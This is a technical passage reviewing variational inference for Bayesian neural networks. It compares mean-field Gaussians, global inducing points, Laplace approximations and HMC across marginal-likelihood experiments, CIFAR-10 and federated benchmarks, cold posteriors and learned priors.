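Computing a KL divergence from an ELBO requires a separate estimate of the log marginal likelihood. Bui computed the KL divergence this way in 2021. Bui's code runs annealed importance sampling and mean-field inference on simple Bayesian neural networks, according to the *variational_biases_bnn* page on kandi, a software directory.

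Annealed importance sampling moves gradually from the prior to the posterior through distributions proportional to p(w)·p(D|w)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. For each sample, it does the following:

1. Draw weights from the prior and set the sample's importance weight to 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount Δ and multiply the importance weight by p(D|w)^Δ.
3. Move the network's weights with a few Markov chain steps that leave the new distribution unchanged.
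4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average importance weight is an unbiased estimate of p(D). Its logarithm is lower than log p(D) on average, so subtracting an ELBO from it tends to understate the KL divergence. Bui's *Biases in variational Bayesian neural networks* presents preliminary results in which many variational families, not just mean-field, were poor for choosing between models.

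Rochussen and Fortuin repeated this kind of test in 2026 and included global inducing points. They generated data from the model itself, so misspecification could not distort the results. To do this, they drew a function from the prior of a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and added noise of standard deviation 0.1. They estimated the marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior, and varied the assumed noise from 0.01 to 10.

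Every method approximated the posterior less well as the assumed noise shrank, but Gaussians fitted directly to the weights worsened more, whether they included correlations within a unit, within a layer, between all the weights or not at all. As in Bui's work, the ELBO of these methods favoured too much noise. The estimate of the marginal likelihood is probably least reliable at low noise, where few draws from the prior fit the data. With ten million draws, or about e¹⁶, simple averaging becomes doubtful once the posterior's KL divergence from the prior exceeds about 16 nats. All the methods share this estimate, so an error in it would not change their order.

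Optimisation difficulties may partly explain the full-covariance Gaussian's very poor fit. This network has 440 weights, excluding biases, so the covariance matrix has about 97,000 distinct entries. Rochussen and Fortuin had to train the full-covariance Gaussian with a learning rate ten times lower than they used for the other Gaussians, and they found global inducing points much more stable to train. Foong and colleagues also suspected optimisation difficulties when their full-covariance Gaussian did poorly on the UCI data.

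In the two-weight network, lower noise makes the posterior harder to approximate with independent layers. When the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap between the log marginal likelihood and the ELBO rises from 2.2 to 4.5 nats for independent Gaussians, but only from 0.9 to about 1.0 for global inducing points. Lower noise makes the ridge in the posterior thinner, so independent Gaussians over the weights have to be narrower, whereas a second layer that depends on the first can follow the ridge.

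The bias in the noise estimate also has a simple form. Take a chain of L weights with n observations at x = 1, where the observations have mean 1 and their squared deviations from it sum to S. When the noise is small, the gap for independent Gaussians grows as

(L − 1)/2 · log(n/σ²).

With n observations and L layers, the exact evidence is highest at a noise variance of about S/(n − 1), and the mean-field ELBO is highest at about S/(n − L). For ten layers and 20 observations, the mean-field estimate is therefore nearly twice the exact one. The bias increases with depth because the mean-field approximation treats the layers as independent and has to fit a separate narrow distribution to each.

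### Regression and image benchmarks

Ober and Aitchison compared global inducing points with mean-field inference in neural networks and with local inducing points in deep Gaussian processes, using 20 random splits of each of the five smallest UCI regression datasets. Global inducing points had a higher ELBO in almost every case but not always a higher test log likelihood, a mismatch the researchers attribute to misspecification. Mean-field inference did very badly when it also had to learn the scale of the prior, because its bound was too loose for learning a useful scale.

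Ober and Aitchison's main image experiment used CIFAR-10 and a small residual network with 32 channels in every layer. They used neither data augmentation nor tempering, so the objective remained a true bound on the log evidence. The hybrid in the table uses a mean-field approximation for the lower layers and global inducing points for the top layer.

| Posterior | Accuracy | Test log likelihood | ELBO per training image | Seconds per epoch |
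| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-field | 80.27% | −0.58 | −1.06 | 19 |
| Local inducing points | 78.96% | −0.62 | −0.84 | 33 |
| Hybrid | 83.33% | −0.49 | −0.91 | 25 |
| Global inducing points | 86.70% | −0.40 | −0.68 | 65 |

The times are for the smaller MNIST images and a simpler prior, because a software fault slowed the necessary convolutions on larger images. They are a better guide to relative computation than to the time needed for CIFAR-10.

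All four rows use the same model, so differences in the ELBO are differences in KL divergence. Over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the global posterior is about 19,000 nats closer to the true posterior than the mean-field one, and about 8,000 nats closer than the local one. The comparison with local inducing points comes closest to isolating the effect of links between layers, because both methods define each layer by a regression onto pseudo-outputs. In that comparison, the global method was 7.7 percentage points more accurate. However, the local method must also learn separate inducing inputs for every layer, and some of the difference may come from how well each method trained.

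Below the top method, the ranking depends on the measure. Local inducing points had a much better ELBO than mean-field inference but lower accuracy and a lower test log likelihood. The hybrid had a worse ELBO than local inducing points, but its accuracy was more than four points higher. The ranking can also depend on the prior. With a prior that had only one learned scale per layer, local inducing points were more accurate than mean-field inference, at 79.46% compared with 77.65%.

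The hybrid achieved about half of the full method's improvement in accuracy over mean-field inference, with much less extra computation. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (Taylor, Mueller and Bessac, 2026) uses a related hybrid for models that stand in for slow simulations, with mean-field lower layers and an exact conditional distribution for the last layer and the noise covariance. Its experiments compare different combinations of data sources, so they don't measure how much modelling the dependence between layers improves predictions.

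In 2021, Ober and Aitchison knew of no variational method that beat 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without changing the model or tempering the posterior. Dusenberry and colleagues had reported a better result in 2020, but they treated only a small perturbation of each weight matrix as random and optimised the other parameters. Wenzel and colleagues reached 88.5% in 2020 by sampling without tempering, but they used data augmentation.

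*Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Tomczak et al., 2021) also improved mean-field inference. It gives the prior's parameters their own distribution and removes them from the objective analytically. The resulting bounds are tighter, and mean-field inference worked well with them even in deep models. Because the method extends the prior as well as improving the bound, its success does not show that independent layers approximate the original posterior well.

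### Training across several devices

Bronckers (2022), in *Global Inducing Point Posterior Approximations for Federated Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested global inducing points in federated learning, where several devices (clients) train a shared model without pooling their data. The approximate posterior is the prior multiplied by one factor per client, and each client repeatedly refines its own factor while holding the others fixed. With global inducing points, a client's factor consists of its own inducing inputs, pseudo-outputs and precisions.

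The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. The two tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult) and whether a customer will open a term deposit (Bank). In the uneven split, five of the ten clients held 95% of the data. The table gives test log likelihoods.

| Training | Adult: mean-field | Adult: global | Bank: mean-field | Bank: global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
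| One client | −0.356 | −0.315 | −0.250 | −0.213 |
| Ten clients, even split, one at a time | −0.331 | −0.324 | −0.235 | −0.232 |
| Ten clients, even split, all at once | −0.438 | −0.356 | −0.392 | −0.241 |
| Ten clients, uneven split, one at a time | −0.365 | −0.328 | −0.239 | −0.225 |
| Ten clients, uneven split, all at once | −0.422 | −0.353 | −0.325 | −0.253 |

Global inducing points scored higher than mean-field inference in every row, but the largest gaps are partly due to differences in training speed. When all clients updated at once, Bronckers had to reduce each mean-field update to a fifth of its size to keep training stable, while global inducing points needed no reduction. With the smaller updates, mean-field inference had not converged on the even split when training ended.

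The smaller gaps are also uncertain. At convergence, federated mean-field inference should give the same answer as training on all the data together, but its score on Adult was 0.025 higher with ten clients updating in turn than with one client. That difference is more than half of the 0.041 by which it trailed global inducing points with one client. Bronckers says training was too slow to tune the settings properly. Mean-field inference is also the study's only baseline with independent layers, and it leaves out correlations within layers too, so the comparison can't separate the value of modelling dependence between layers from that of modelling correlations within them.

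With one client, global inducing points took about twice as long as mean-field inference. With ten clients, they took 3.4 to 4 times as long, because every client had to pass all the other clients' inducing points through the network to reconstruct the posterior.

### Cold posteriors

Deliberately distorting the Bayesian posterior often improves predictions, so the posterior is not always best for prediction. Ober cites work by Wenzel and colleagues and others in which making the posterior artificially narrow improved performance dramatically. This is called the cold posterior effect.

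For sampling methods, a cold posterior is the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. Variational methods usually shrink the KL term instead, as Ober and Aitchison did for ResNet-18. The two approaches are similar where the data are informative but differ where the data contain no information. If the prior precision is 1, lowering the temperature to 1/20 raises the posterior precision there to 20, while dividing the KL term by 20 leaves it at 1.

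The effect could come from a misspecified model, a biased approximation, or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images that a simple application of Bayes' rule does not account for. Izmailov and colleagues argued from their long HMC runs that the effect disappears without augmentation. Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the way people select data causes the effect. If a dataset includes an image only when three independent labellers agree, its label provides the evidence of three observations, but the usual likelihood includes it only once.

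Izmailov and colleagues also used their HMC runs to test whether near-exact inference improves predictions. HMC outperformed both ordinary training and deep ensembles on test data similar to the training data, but it generalised surprisingly badly when the inputs changed, for example through added image noise. More accurate inference can therefore make predictions worse if the prior is unsuitable for the new inputs. The chains had not mixed fully in weight space, so these results are an imperfect test of the exact posterior.

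### Better priors and better inference

Rochussen and Fortuin separated the effect of the prior from that of the inference method by learning the prior. Their model, the Bayesian neural network process, uses an inference network to build a posterior for each dataset in a related collection, like the earlier method of Ashman and colleagues. The means and covariances of the Gaussian prior over the weights are also trainable, and all the datasets share this prior.

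Training divides each dataset into context points, which determine the posterior, and target points, which the model must predict. The objective is

log q(targets | context) + ELBO(context),

averaged over the datasets. The first term rewards good predictions, while the ELBO rewards both an accurate posterior and a prior that suits the data. The ELBO alone was much harder to optimise, and on some tasks training could not escape the behaviour of the standard prior from which it started.

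The learned priors produced functions almost indistinguishable from the real ones, including sawtooth waves and functions that jump between two values. Rochussen and Fortuin then compared six inference methods on the same network, with either the standard or the learned prior: SWAG, mean-field inference, global inducing points, their own method, HMC and Langevin Monte Carlo, a sampler that takes one gradient step per proposal. They used 16 test datasets for each of three kinds of artificial function and 16 for rainfall over central Europe. In the rainfall task, they removed all the context points from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior.

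The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but the methods still differed considerably when they all used it. Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that a good prior does not remove the need for accurate inference. Comparing methods under the learned prior gives better evidence about inference quality than comparing them under the standard prior, where a poor approximation may do well because its errors cancel the model's. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of dependence between layers, because the methods also differ in their treatment of symmetries, flexibility within layers and optimisation.

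HMC was also a limited reference in these tests. On the artificial functions, each run took 5,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and kept every fiftieth sample, leaving about 90.

Learning a prior requires enough related datasets. In one test, Rochussen and Fortuin trained on measurements of male and female abalone, a kind of shellfish, and predicted the ages of infant abalone. With only two training datasets, the fully learned prior overfitted. The best model learned 80% of the prior and fixed the rest at standard values. On a genetic task with ten training datasets, learning half of the prior worked best.

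### Laplace against global inducing points

These studies do not rank the Laplace approximation against global inducing points. Foong and colleagues compared Laplace with HMC before Ober and Aitchison introduced global inducing points. The main comparisons by Ober and Aitchison, Bronckers, and Rochussen and Fortuin include global inducing points but not the Laplace approximation.

Linearised Laplace with a full covariance matrix reproduced the wider uncertainty that HMC found between clusters, and global inducing points did the same in a separate experiment. Both methods can therefore correct this failure of mean-field inference in small networks. It is unclear which is closer to HMC, because the two experiments used different data, activation functions and network depths.

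Accuracy figures from separate papers are even less informative. When Immer, Bauer and colleagues used KFAC to choose the prior, their residual network reached 86.1% on CIFAR-10, close to the 86.7% of global inducing points. But the networks and training procedures differed, and the 86.1% came from a single trained network rather than an average over a posterior. In regression, linearised Laplace keeps the trained network's mean prediction and can improve only the uncertainty estimate around it, whereas global inducing points can change both.

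The ELBO would not settle the question either. For the two-weight network, the full GGN posterior has an ELBO of about −40, compared with −4.2 for independent Gaussians and −2.9 for global inducing points. The −40 figure applies to sampled Laplace but not to linearised Laplace, whose predictions at the data point are almost exactly right.

A fair test would give both methods the same network, prior and noise, and compare their predictions with those from long sampling runs, both near the training data and far from it. This is still difficult for large networks, and *Bayesian Computation in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that traditional Markov chain methods are too slow and use too much memory for deep learning. For small networks, Kobialka and colleagues ran 10,000 chains in 2026, which shows that a much better reference than a single HMC run is now possible. The test should also include the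 same Laplace posterior without its cross-layer blocks, and local inducing points alongside global ones, to measure the value of cross-layer dependence itself.
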